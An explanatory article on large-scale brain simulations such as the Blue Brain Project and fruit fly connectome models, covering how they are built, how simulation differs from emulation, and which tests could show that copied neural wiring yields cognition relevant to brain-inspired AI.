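# Large-scale brain simulations and what they show about brain-inspired AI

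## What a brain simulation is and why it bears on AI

A brain simulation is a computer program that represents the cells of all or part of a nervous system and calculates how their activity changes from moment to moment. Neuroscientists write these programs to test ideas about how brains work. Simulations also bear on artificial intelligence because the human brain has general intelligence, so a close enough software copy of one would be an intelligent machine. Its builders might not need to understand how intelligence works.

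Several large projects have attempted parts of the task of simulating a brain. The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram began in Lausanne in 2005, set out to rebuild pieces of rodent brain in software from laboratory measurements. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that began in 2013, initially aimed to simulate a whole human brain. Spaun, a model of 2.5 million neurons that Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada published in 2012, recognises digits, remembers lists and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It uses functions that its designers worked out beforehand. Fruit fly models, most of them from 2024 onwards, simulate the fly's brain from its measured wiring diagram and use simple rules or training to fill in what the diagram lacks.

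### Neurons, synapses and wiring diagrams

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its branches, called dendrites, collect input, and a long fibre called the axon carries output to other cells. The neuron has a small voltage across its outer membrane, which incoming signals raise or lower. When the voltage rises far enough, the neuron produces a spike, a pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the axon. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so they carry information mainly through their timing and frequency.

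An axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a narrow junction where the arriving spike releases a chemical that changes the voltage of the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses make that cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones make it less likely. The size of the effect is called the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and most neuroscientists regard this change, called plasticity, as a main basis of learning and memory.

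The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. The human brain has more than 100 trillion points of connection between neurons, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses, in all or part of a nervous system. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section with an electron microscope, and trace every cell from section to section with software and human proofreaders. As of September 2025, they had made complete connectomes only for small animals, including the worm and the adult fly, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The largest dense map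 from a mouse covered one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on forecasting, compares scanning a brain with reading out the weights of an artificial neural network. Present-day scans reveal less than this comparison suggests. Electron microscopy shows where the synapses are but, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, very little about the transmitters, receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly each synapse acts. A modeller who has only the connectome must guess the weights, for instance by using the number of synapses between two cells as a proxy for the strength of their connection.

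### How a simulation runs

The program stores each neuron's state as a few numbers, such as its present voltage and the time since it last fired, along with a list of connections, each with a weight. It divides time into small steps, often a tenth of a millisecond, which makes 10,000 steps per simulated second. At each step, the program adds up the weighted input that has just arrived at each neuron and applies a rule that turns the old state and this input into a new state. If the new voltage passes a threshold, the program records a spike, resets the voltage, and passes the spike on to every downstream neuron, scaled by the weight of the connection. To run an experiment, the researcher makes some neurons fire, such as the ones that respond to sugar on a fly's tongue, and tracks where the activity spreads.

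Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the scheme down compactly. For Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a system has a state $x(t)$ that develops by a rule $f$ under an input $I$, and a second rule $g$ reads an output from the state:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

Nearly every model from worm to human fits this form. The disagreements concern what belongs in $x$ and how anyone could find out $f$.

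Much of $f$ consists of numbers, such as how fast a neuron recovers after a spike and how strong a given synapse is. Any number that measurements don't determine is a free parameter, which the modeller has to choose or fit to data. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even one model neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of parameters, and detailed versions often have millions. He considers the shortage of data for setting them a bigger obstacle than the computation, since a single chip from the 1980s could already run about 2,000 simple neurons.

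### How much detail to keep

The rate unit is the simplest model neuron in common use. It represents a neuron by one number, its average firing rate, which it computes from the weighted sum of its inputs. Artificial neural networks consist of roughly similar units. A rate unit does not represent the timing of individual spikes, so it cannot reproduce anything in a brain that depends on whether two spikes arrive together or a few milliseconds apart.

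The usual point neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, lets the sum drain away slowly, and fires a spike when the sum passes a threshold. It represents the whole cell as a single point with one voltage, so it leaves out the cell's shape. In a real neuron, an input far out on a dendrite can have a weaker or slower effect than the same input close to the cell body, and neighbouring inputs on one branch can amplify each other.

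A multi-compartment neuron model represents the cell's shape. The modeller divides the cell into many linked segments, each with its own voltage and usually its own ion channels, the protein pores that let current through the membrane. Blue Brain built its simulated tissue from neurons of this type. This adds many free parameters, because the modeller must decide how many channels of each kind to put in each segment, and for most cells nobody has measured that. Even these models generally leave out the slower chemistry inside the cell, where changes in genes and proteins alter its behaviour over hours. Most network models also leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and neuromodulators, chemicals that shift the activity of whole populations of neurons at once.

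Sandberg and Bostrom ranked brain simulations by detail on eleven levels, from the abstract modules of classic AI down to quantum interactions between molecules. An informal poll at a workshop they held in Oxford in May 2007 put the level needed to simulate a whole human brain at 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds the electrical state of the membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. A handful of participants thought higher or lower levels might be necessary or sufficient. The poll is nearly twenty years old and records opinion, but the trade-off behind it still holds. A more detailed simulation needs far more computing power but far less understanding of the brain, so a modeller who doesn't know what a brain region computes may still be able to simulate its cells.

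### Simulation and emulation

Neuroscientists often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. In the stricter usage of Sandberg and Bostrom, which Zanichelli and colleagues adopt, a simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In the notation above, suppose a second system has state $X$ and rule $F$. It simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the original's. It emulates the first if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ once the states are relabelled.

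Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. Even a system of three neurons can become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model would then behave as the brain might have behaved on another occasion.

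Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, because its training rewards it for reproducing the statistics of the text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different minds could have written the same pages, so even a perfect imitation of the text cannot recover the diarist's mind.

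Emulation and accuracy are separate properties of a model. A network with a fly's measured wiring may have the right sort of causes inside it and still predict the fly's behaviour badly because its free parameters are wrong. A language model may predict a person's next sentence well with nothing brain-like inside. The term "brain simulator" is still used loosely. In his essay, Schons says that language models are not brain simulators, since their architecture differs from the brain's as a jet's does from a bird's. Yet in a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, he calls them brain simulators "in a sense".

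Schons would call a model an emulation only if it had a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. By his account, no existing model has all of these, so "brain simulation," used loosely, is the safer name for everything from Blue Brain to the fly models.

### Three routes to advanced machine minds

In September 2014, shortly after his book *Superintelligence* appeared, Bostrom wrote *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* for The Conversation. The article describes several ways of reaching human-level machine intelligence, three of which are relevant here.

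The most literal approach is to copy a particular brain. Technicians would freeze or vitrify the brain, slice it, image the slices, and map the connections between neurons from the images. They would then combine the map with models of each type of neuron and run the resulting simulation on a large enough computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

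The opposite approach is to design an AI from scratch, working out from first principles how an intelligent system should operate and borrowing little or nothing from biology. Bostrom preferred this approach for safety reasons, because it would be more likely to force the builders to understand their own machine. He compared it to working out the answers in an exam instead of copying a classmate's.

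The hybrid path between these, which Bostrom called neuromorphic AI, takes part of a system's structure from brains and leaves the rest to design or training. How much a system must borrow to count as neuromorphic is open to dispute. Bostrom listed neural networks, reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and layered perception among the things already known about the brain, and today's leading AI systems use all three in some form. Bray (2011), a Cambridge biologist, judged the resemblance of neural networks and genetic algorithms to anything biological "purely superficial". He distinguished them from explicit attempts to reproduce the brain's circuitry, such as Blue Brain. On his view, the AI of 2011 had borrowed little more than a name from biology, and a test of the hybrid path would need systems that use measured neural structure.

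Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a continuum between inferring useful principles from brains and copying brains in detail, in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a post in an online series on Bostrom's book. Growing knowledge of the brain could make emulations cheaper, reproduce single features of human thought, or improve other AI, all before anyone had an affordable copy of a person. He added that if neuroscience stayed poor while imaging and computing became very good, a working emulation might arrive suddenly.

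### Can copying replace understanding?

That last possibility depends on Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 hypothesis that emulating a brain requires a database of all the relevant low-level facts and the local rules by which each component changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of the whole system. Someone can know how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way. For example, if rhythmic firing across the brain helps to bind the features of an object into one perception, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if its builders have never heard of that theory.

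Sandberg and Bostrom accept that builders need some theory to decide which data are relevant, and some grasp of higher-level function to tell whether the result works. Whole brain emulation also depends on scale separation, meaning that events on one scale can be predicted without tracking everything on much smaller scales. An engineer can emulate a computer by following its bits and ignoring the currents in its transistors. This doesn't work for a turbulent fluid, because small eddies affect large ones. If brains are like computers in this respect, some level of detail will be enough, but if they are like turbulence, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom mention experiments in which stimulating individual neurons changed an animal's sensory decisions. This is a concern for models that average over groups of neurons, and a lesser one for models that simulate every cell.

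The blog post *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* makes a case for scale separation, although it is skeptical of the copying approach. It argues that evolution shaped brains to process signals robustly, so the physical variables that carry signals should be largely isolated from the far more numerous ones that do not. Artificial ears and eyes work for this reason. But an artificial ear sends its signals to a living brain that can adapt to them, so its success is weak evidence that the brain itself could be replaced. In the comments, the writer expects uploads, meaning emulations of particular people, to come through reverse engineering if they come at all. On that view, builders would have to work out what the parts do before they could rebuild them, which the 2008 premise was supposed to make unnecessary.

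Bostrom himself thought the plan could also go off course if partial success were enough to build a different kind of AI. He wrote in The Conversation that emulation research would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. According to Katja Grace's summary of *Superintelligence*, an AI that takes only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a human being. This matters because part of the appeal of emulation is the hope that a copied person would keep human values.

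*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more recent and detailed version of this worry. It argues that partial emulations will come first because it is easier to reproduce some of the brain's abilities than all of them, and that AI developers will use them. Researchers who cannot measure a mechanism will also be tempted to train a substitute that is useful but not necessarily humanlike. The result might act like a person for half a minute and then drift away from human behavior. The essay's author admits to being no expert in neuroscience, and the argument assumes that partial copies of brains are useful to AI developers. The history of existing projects provides a test of that assumption.

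That history bears on two questions. The first is whether copying neural structure has yet produced cognition without the builders fully understanding how. Cognition here means roughly the flexible use of information in situations the model was not set up for. An impressive demonstration does not settle this question, because the ability may have come from the designers, from training, or from the rules that connect the model to its simulated senses and muscles. The second is what the record implies about the feasibility of copying a whole brain and of building AI that borrows only part of its design from one. Expectations are now high, with scientists in the Allen Institute article estimating three to eight years for a full emulation of a fruit fly or a zebrafish and a few decades for a human brain.

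## How to tell cognition from realistic brain activity

Brain simulations usually produce lifelike activity long before they do anything an animal does. Modellers call a simulation's dynamics realistic when statistics of its activity, such as firing rates and rhythms, resemble recordings from real tissue. Comparing the two is a sensible way to check that the simulated cells and connections are not badly wrong, but a match is weak evidence of cognition, the flexible use of stored or inferred information to perceive, remember, choose or learn. The brain activity of a patient under deep anaesthesia is real, for example, but the patient is doing none of these things.

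Two studies of much smaller systems, one of three lobster neurons and the other of a chip from an old games console, show that activity and function can be only loosely related.

### Many circuits with the same rhythm

A small cluster of neurons drives the muscles of a lobster's stomach in a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm. A pacemaker group fires a burst, followed by the LP neuron and then the PY neurons, and each cycle takes about one and a half seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a lobster must set the properties of its cells and synapses to produce this pattern.

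They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses and built every combination from a fixed menu. Each synapse took one of five strengths, from zero up to a value that more or less clamps the receiving cell, and the three synapses onto PY had a sixth option. The menu also held five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved as the real cells do in isolation. The number of possible circuits was therefore

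$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 20{,}250{,}000$$

and the group simulated all of them.

In 4,047,375 circuits, a fifth of the total, the cells burst in the right order with a pause after the pacemaker. To set a stricter standard, the group measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. They kept only the circuits in which every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average, which left 452,516, or 2.2% of the total. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses spanned the full range of strengths tested, from absent to maximal. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in the living animal.

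Someone who tuned such a model until it matched the recordings could not tell from the match which of the 452,516 settings was the lobster's. The percentages probably overstate how often a circuit with arbitrary parameters would produce a realistic rhythm, because Prinz and colleagues built their circuits from neurons that already behaved properly. Even so, a good match to the rhythm is weak evidence that the model's parameters are right.

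There may also be no single correct set of circuit parameters. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reported that many important parameters vary two- to sixfold between real animals, and suggested that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, checked the claim that circuits vary widely against their own experiments and models and were not persuaded that it was settled. The modelling result, that circuits with different parameters can behave similarly, has held up better. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, which used a different and simpler kind of network, circuits with closely similar pyloric rhythms still had seven of their 15 parameters spread over more than 94% of the permitted range.

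This suggests that a copy of a brain might work without every number being exact, but models that start from a connectome face a complication. When Prinz and colleagues kept all the synapses fixed and swapped in different versions of the neurons, the rhythms could change completely. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study built on the same model, found that the rhythm is more robust to changes in the synapses than to changes in the neurons' own ion channels, which a connectome hardly shows. However, a three-cell rhythm generator may be a poor guide to a whole brain, and nobody knows how far these results apply.

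### Brain-like signals from a games console

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, as if the chip were an animal. Engineers already know how the chip works, so anyone can check the conclusions. Enthusiasts had built the simulator by photographing the silicon of several chips under a microscope and tracing 3,510 transistors and their connections. It was accurate enough to run the original games for the Atari console, which used a nearly identical chip. The paper treated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviours.

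They first damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay permanently on, then checked whether it could still draw the first frame of each game. It failed in all three games for 1,560 transistors, in two for 200, and in only one for 186. The remaining 45% or so made no difference. The 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Knowing which games depend on a transistor tells us little about what it does.

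Recordings from the chip also resembled brain recordings. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as cells in the visual system respond to features of a scene, although none of them had a direct role in setting that brightness. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated while larger groups were strongly coordinated, as in neural tissue. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms, with a spread of frequencies like that in brain recordings. Jonas and Kording could explain all of these patterns as by-products of the chip's normal operation.

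A games console chip can have brain-like statistics, so realistic dynamics are not enough to conclude that a system thinks. Jonas and Kording are careful about generalising from processors to brains, and they only simulated the chip starting up, with nobody playing, but their point does not depend on chips being like brains.

One result from the same study favours copying. The simulator ran the games using only the traced wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor, without any account of what the adders or registers were for. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped the same would be true of brains. But the chip is a much easier case than a brain, because all its transistors are of one type and engineers know exactly how each one turns input into output. Modellers don't know this for most neurons.

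### Four tests of a brain model

Realistic activity is not enough to show cognition, so the model has to perform a task, and its performance has to be attributed to the right component. Four tests cover most of the possible mistakes.

1. *Performance.* Does the model carry out a task, and how does its score compare with chance and with the animal's?
2. *Wiring.* Does the ability vanish when someone shuffles the connections, or is the interface doing the work?
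3. *Novelty.* Does the model cope with inputs outside those used to set it up, and does it learn from them?
4. *Damage.* Does losing a part of the model cause the same errors as losing that part of the animal?

The performance test compares a model with chance and with the real animal. Suppose a simulated fly has to turn left or right towards a smell. It would be correct half the time by guessing, so a score of 70% shows that something in the model is sensitive to the smell. To judge whether 70% is a good score, we need to know how real flies do in the same arena. If they score 72%, the model is about as good as a fly, but if they score 95%, it is missing something important. A model's size and detail do not measure how well it performs a task. Chris Eliasmith, who led the work on Spaun, and Oliver Trujillo have likewise argued that large brain models need to be closely tied to behaviour.

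The wiring test needs a control, a copy of the model with shuffled connections in which each neuron keeps its number of connections and their signs. If the shuffled model does just as well, the measured wiring was not responsible for the ability. A modeller should run many shuffles, because a single one might do unusually well or badly by chance. The ability could also come from the interface, meaning the rules or trained network that turn sensations into neural input and neural activity into movement. The Carboncopies Foundation points out in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, its response to a much-publicised demonstration in March 2026, that a simulated body that can already walk and balance can turn almost any signal into something that looks like behaviour. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) illustrated this in *The digital sphinx* by getting a simulated fly body to walk realistically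 with a worm's connectome. If the interface is a trained network, it should be retrained from scratch on each shuffled model. Otherwise a shuffled model may fail only because the interface was trained on the original wiring.

The novelty test should use a smell or situation that played no part in setting the model's free parameters, because a model tuned on the responses of sugar-sensing neurons may well predict those same responses. Learning should come from the model's own rules for changing its synapses while it runs. If an outside algorithm adjusts the weights beforehand, that is training, and the results are due largely to the training data and the modeller's choice of goal. The surroundings must also be rich enough for the model to make mistakes. If only one action makes sense at each moment, as the Carboncopies Foundation suspects was the case in the 2026 demonstration, observers can't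 tell a decision from a fixed sequence.

A modeller applying the damage test only has to compare two systems. Jonas and Kording attempted a much harder inference with the Donkey Kong transistors, trying to work out what a part does from what happens when it breaks. If silencing a group of cells stops a real fly from grooming but not from feeding, silencing the same group in the model should do the same, whatever those cells compute. Marder's work on crabs suggests that this test will separate models that look the same in ordinary conditions. Her animals all coped well with large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium, but extreme changes disrupted their rhythms in different ways, revealing differences in their underlying parameters. The 452,516 lobster circuits match on 15 features in undisturbed conditions, but many would presumably behave differently from one another under the same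 extreme changes.

Tests of performance and novelty help show whether a model has any cognition, while tests of wiring and damage help show where its abilities came from. A chess program can play well and handle unfamiliar positions without containing any copy of a brain. A model could also be wired like a brain and respond to damage like one, yet do nothing more demanding than a knee-jerk reflex.

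### Published yardsticks

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute sets out levels of success for brain emulation. The first two are collections of data. Level 1 is an inventory of the brain's parts or a complete scan, and level 2 combines the two into a database. A level 3 emulation produces basic activity typical of the species, such as the patterns of sleep or waking. Level 4 requires the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and level 5 requires activity characteristic of one particular brain. Level 6 covers emulations that could fill a person's social role, have that person's experiences, or be a continuation of that person. Realistic dynamics are enough for level 3, but level 4 also requires tests of performance and novelty, which is a very large step.

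Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on brain emulation, complained in MIRI's 2014 interview *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* that the early document dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data. He thought it skipped the hard part, system identification, which means working out the rule inside a black box from its inputs and outputs. He said that anyone who takes on that problem has to decide early what a satisfactory emulation would be.

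Zanichelli and colleagues use two sets of scales rather than a single ranking. The first set covers a model's output: how complex its behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality it has, whether it copes with situations unlike those it was built on, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. The second covers its internals, from the accuracy of the wiring and the share of neurons present to plasticity, neuromodulation and timing. They use these scales to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs to count as an emulation, though a model can meet this minimum and still be inaccurate. They also say that the field has no standard evaluation criteria, and they would like future criteria to include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances as well as predictions of activity.

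Another yardstick comes from NeuroAI, the field that joins neuroscience and AI. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and co-authors including Tolias and Tsao, proposed an embodied Turing test. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world about as skilfully as the living one. The test focuses on abilities that all animals share after 500 million years of evolution, rather than on chess and language.

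Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that behaviour alone is too little. Under their NeuroAI Turing test, a model's internal activity must also be as close to an animal's as one animal's is to another's. Let $X_i$ be the responses recorded from animal $i$ to some set of stimuli, $X_m$ the model's responses to the same stimuli, and $\mathcal{M}$ a measure of the distance between two sets of responses. They then collect two groups of distances:

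$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two groups and the model's distances are not systematically larger. This is a good standard because it replaces the vague goal of a "high" correlation with a level that living animals actually reach. Some models already come close on common recordings from the part of the macaque brain that recognises objects, where they reach about 90% of the level at which one animal's responses predict another's. Models fall far short in a frontal area of the macaque brain, and Feather and colleagues conclude that no model of a whole brain would pass.

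The pass mark that Feather and colleagues propose is weak in small studies. With three animals and a symmetrical measure, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and the animals. A rank-sum test, which is one of the tests they suggest, cannot produce a p-value below 0.05 from two groups of three. The model would then pass or fail on whether its distances look larger, with no statistical support either way. They accept that limited data can make the pass mark too lenient, and recommend larger and more varied recordings.

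The same model would score very differently on these yardsticks. A network with real wiring and detailed neurons scores well on the internal scales of Zanichelli and colleagues even if it does nothing interesting. An artificial network trained to recognise photographs scores poorly on those scales because it has artificial connections, one type of unit and no real dynamics over time, yet it can approach the pass mark of Feather and colleagues for a visual area. Feather and colleagues report that spiking networks, although biologically more plausible, often predict neural responses or behaviour less well than ordinary artificial networks. They also count superhuman performance as a sign that a model is not brain-like, although it would be an advantage in a product. None of the four yardsticks requires a rewired control, so a model could do well on several of them without anyone having checked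 whether its copied wiring matters.

### Whether the inside has to match

These differences reflect a dispute about whether matching an animal's behaviour is enough. The case for behaviour is strongest where the aim is a useful machine. A chess program can be judged by its play alone, and people attribute thought to one another without examining any neurons. The lobster results also support this side. If healthy animals of one species produce the same rhythm with widely different parameters, requiring a model to match one animal's parameters would disqualify most of the other animals. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, which criticises research that studies neural circuits without first studying behaviour, cites the microprocessor study as a warning that examining the processor may not be the best way to find out what processes govern behaviour.

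However, the same output can come from very different processes. Feather and colleagues write behaviour as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ turns an input into an internal representation and $g$ turns that into action. Two systems that act differently must differ somewhere inside, but two that act alike may also differ inside, as the worm that walks like a fly shows. This matters when conditions change, because a system that reaches the right answer by a different process may do so only in the situations it was tested on. For someone who hopes to preserve a particular person, the internal processes also matter for their own sake. The Carboncopies Foundation would judge an emulation by correspondence, meaning whether its neurons fire in the patterns, sequences and rhythms of the living animal. Its post proposes checks such as whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one and whether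 it carries an individual's memories.

Defenders of behavioural tests reasonably reply that wide enough testing catches most of these failures anyway. A system that copes with new situations, learns, and makes the animal's characteristic mistakes is hard to dismiss as a lucky imitation. Requiring an internal match also raises the question of what should match, and at what level of detail. Feather and colleagues leave the measure $\mathcal{M}$ to the researcher, so a model may pass on one measure and fail on another.

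Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is clear. Broad, flexible behaviour is good evidence that a system has cognition, and a neuron-by-neuron match is unnecessary. Behaviour alone cannot show that the cognition came from copying a brain, and neither can resemblance to brain recordings, since a network with no copied wiring can resemble them too. The rewired control and the damage test are better tests of that claim because they involve changing the copied part and observing the effect. Showing that a system emulates a particular animal requires all of this evidence and the internal match as well.

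### Whether a fly's feeding or escape counts

The most advanced whole-brain models are of flies, and they are best at simulating simple responses, such as feeding when there is sugar on the tongue or grooming when there is dust on the antennae. How much these models have achieved depends on whether such responses count as cognition.

On one view, only human vanity stops us from calling it cognition when an animal finds food or avoids predators. Brains evolved to do these things, and Zador's group chose such abilities for their test because all animals share them. They also involve more judgement than they seem to. A hungry fly extends its mouthparts for weaker sugar water than a fed one does. A fly that sees a dark shape looming may jump or freeze, depending partly on what it was already doing. Flies can also learn to avoid a smell that has come with an electric shock.

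The opposing view is that a fixed path from a sensor to a muscle is a reflex, however many neurons lie along it. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made this point in the 1980s with imaginary vehicles whose light sensors connect directly to their motors. They seem to seek or fear light, although they contain only a couple of wires. The Carboncopies Foundation compares the 2026 fly demonstration to one of these vehicles. An eLife reviewer of the worm-and-fly study similarly objected that reproducing a stretch of behaviour may be a simple task, and might not be cognitively interesting even in a model built entirely from biological data.

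The working definition of cognition divides the cases fairly well. A response that depends only on the present stimulus is not cognition, whether in a fly or in a person blinking. The same response starts to qualify when it depends on information the animal has stored or worked out, such as whether a smell was dangerous yesterday, and when it adapts to new circumstances. Hunger is a borderline case because it is a stored state but a very simple one. By this definition, a model that only feeds in response to sugar has reproduced a reflex. That can be impressive if the wiring was copied and not designed, because it shows that the connectome carries the information the reflex needs. A model would be a small but real case of copied cognition if it learned to avoid a smell paired with shocks, lost the memory when its memory cells were silenced, and could not learn with shuffled wiring.

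The line between cognition and realistic brain activity has to stay fixed once someone has drawn it. Critics of AI have often reclassified an ability as mere calculation as soon as a machine had it, and they could do the same with a fly's abilities once a simulation reproduces them.

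## Rebuilding a piece of cortex from measurements: the Blue Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project spent nearly twenty years building brain tissue in software from laboratory measurements, without first deciding what the tissue computes. It mainly modelled the somatosensory cortex of the young rat, a part of the brain's outer sheet that processes touch. Earlier detailed models of cortex were small. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes one with 3,560 multi-compartment neurons that produced brain rhythms and epileptic bursts. Its makers considered it an extremely preliminary step towards understanding learning. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presented a circuit of about 31,000 such neurons and 37 million synapses in 0.29 cubic millimetres, about the size of a grain of sand.

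### From rat slices to a circuit

The group recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in thin slices of brain from two-week-old rats. They attached a fine glass electrode to each neuron, injected current to see how it fired, and filled it with a stain that reveals its branches. Only 2,052 neurons stained well enough for experts to sort them by shape, and the group traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. They identified 55 shape types and, from the electrical responses of about 3,900 cells, 11 firing types, such as cells that fire steadily and cells that stutter. Combining shape and firing type gave 207 kinds of neuron. Slicing cuts off branches, so the group used software to regrow the missing ends. They then produced many variants of each cell by slightly changing the angles and lengths of its branches.

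Each kind of cell then needed an electrical model. A multi-compartment model computes the voltage $V_i$ of every segment $i$ from an equation of this sort:

$$C_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = \sum_k g_{k,i}\,(E_k - V_i) + \sum_j \frac{V_j - V_i}{R_{ij}} + I_i$$

$C_i$ is the segment's capacity to store charge. Ion channels of type $k$ pull the voltage towards a value $E_k$ with a strength $g_{k,i}$, which depends on how many channels the segment has and how many are open. The second sum is the current that arrives from neighbouring segments $j$ through a resistance $R_{ij}$, and $I_i$ is the input from synapses. An optimisation algorithm searched for densities of 13 classes of channel at which the model's spikes matched recorded spikes in features such as height, width and frequency. The group copied the resulting densities to other cells of the same type, tested those cells with currents not used in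 the fitting, and kept the roughly 40% that behaved like real neurons.

The group counted the neurons itself because published densities differed by a factor of two and were all too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. It found about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. Software then filled a six-sided column two millimetres tall with neurons, giving each one a random position within its layer and a shape that suited its depth. About 87% of the cells were excitatory.

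The group placed the synapses last, without a microscope image of a circuit to work from. Software found about 638 million contacts, points where one cell's axon came close to another cell's dendrite. Most such points in a real brain have no synapse, and if they all had one, nearly every neighbouring pair of cells would be connected. The group therefore kept only about one contact in 17. They first deleted contacts at random, then removed connections with too few contacts, because real connections usually have several. Finally, they removed more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons and the share of connected pairs agreed with measurements.

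The result has the form of a connectome, but it describes a typical young rat rather than an actual one. Each time the software runs, it produces a different set of connections with the same statistics. To test how much the particular connections mattered, the group built seven versions from the measurements of each of five animals and seven more from the averages, 42 circuits in all. Javier DeFelipe, a senior author of the 2015 paper, later asked in *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"* what a simulation can mean if its circuit is incomplete or combines data from different brain regions.

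Most synapse strengths also had to be estimated. The circuit has 1,941 types of connection between cell shapes, and laboratories had measured the strength of only a few. With the published values, the model's simulated responses were too weak. The group concluded that the experiments had underestimated the strengths, and raised them about threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones until the responses matched. For types without data, they used the average of a broader class. On ten types of connection that they had not used for fitting, simulated and measured responses had a correlation of 0.6, a reasonable match that still allows for sizable errors in individual types.

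### What the small circuit did

With a steady background current, the whole column produced slow bursts, roughly one per second. Slices of real cortex kept in a dish do the same. The fluid in such dishes usually contains about 2 millimolar calcium, while the fluid around neurons in a waking animal contains about half that. Calcium makes synapses release their transmitter more reliably, and in the model it strengthened excitation much more than inhibition. When Markram and colleagues lowered the calcium from 2 to 1 millimolar, the bursts disappeared and the cells fired irregularly and out of sync.

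The group then recorded from real slices at both calcium levels and saw the same shift from synchronous to asynchronous activity. This is the best evidence in the paper because the simulation came before the experiment. The result is less surprising because, as Markram and colleagues acknowledge, simpler network theories had already shown that the balance of excitation and inhibition determines which state a network is in. The detailed model added a specific cause, calcium, and an estimate that the shift occurs between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar, depending on which animal's measurements went into the circuit.

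They next tried to repeat experiments that other laboratories had done on living animals, keeping the same parameters every time, a strategy they called "zero tweak". To imitate the flick of a whisker, they sent a single pulse down 60 simulated fibres from the thalamus, the relay station that passes touch signals to the cortex. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally responded first, as in the animals, although fewer cells than in the real cortex reduced their firing afterwards. Groups of three neurons fired in precisely repeating sequences. Some neurons fired in step with the rest of the population and others did not, as in a study of living animals. Many of the animal experiments used adults, and some used other areas of cortex or other species, so the matches suggest that the effects come from features that cortical circuits share.

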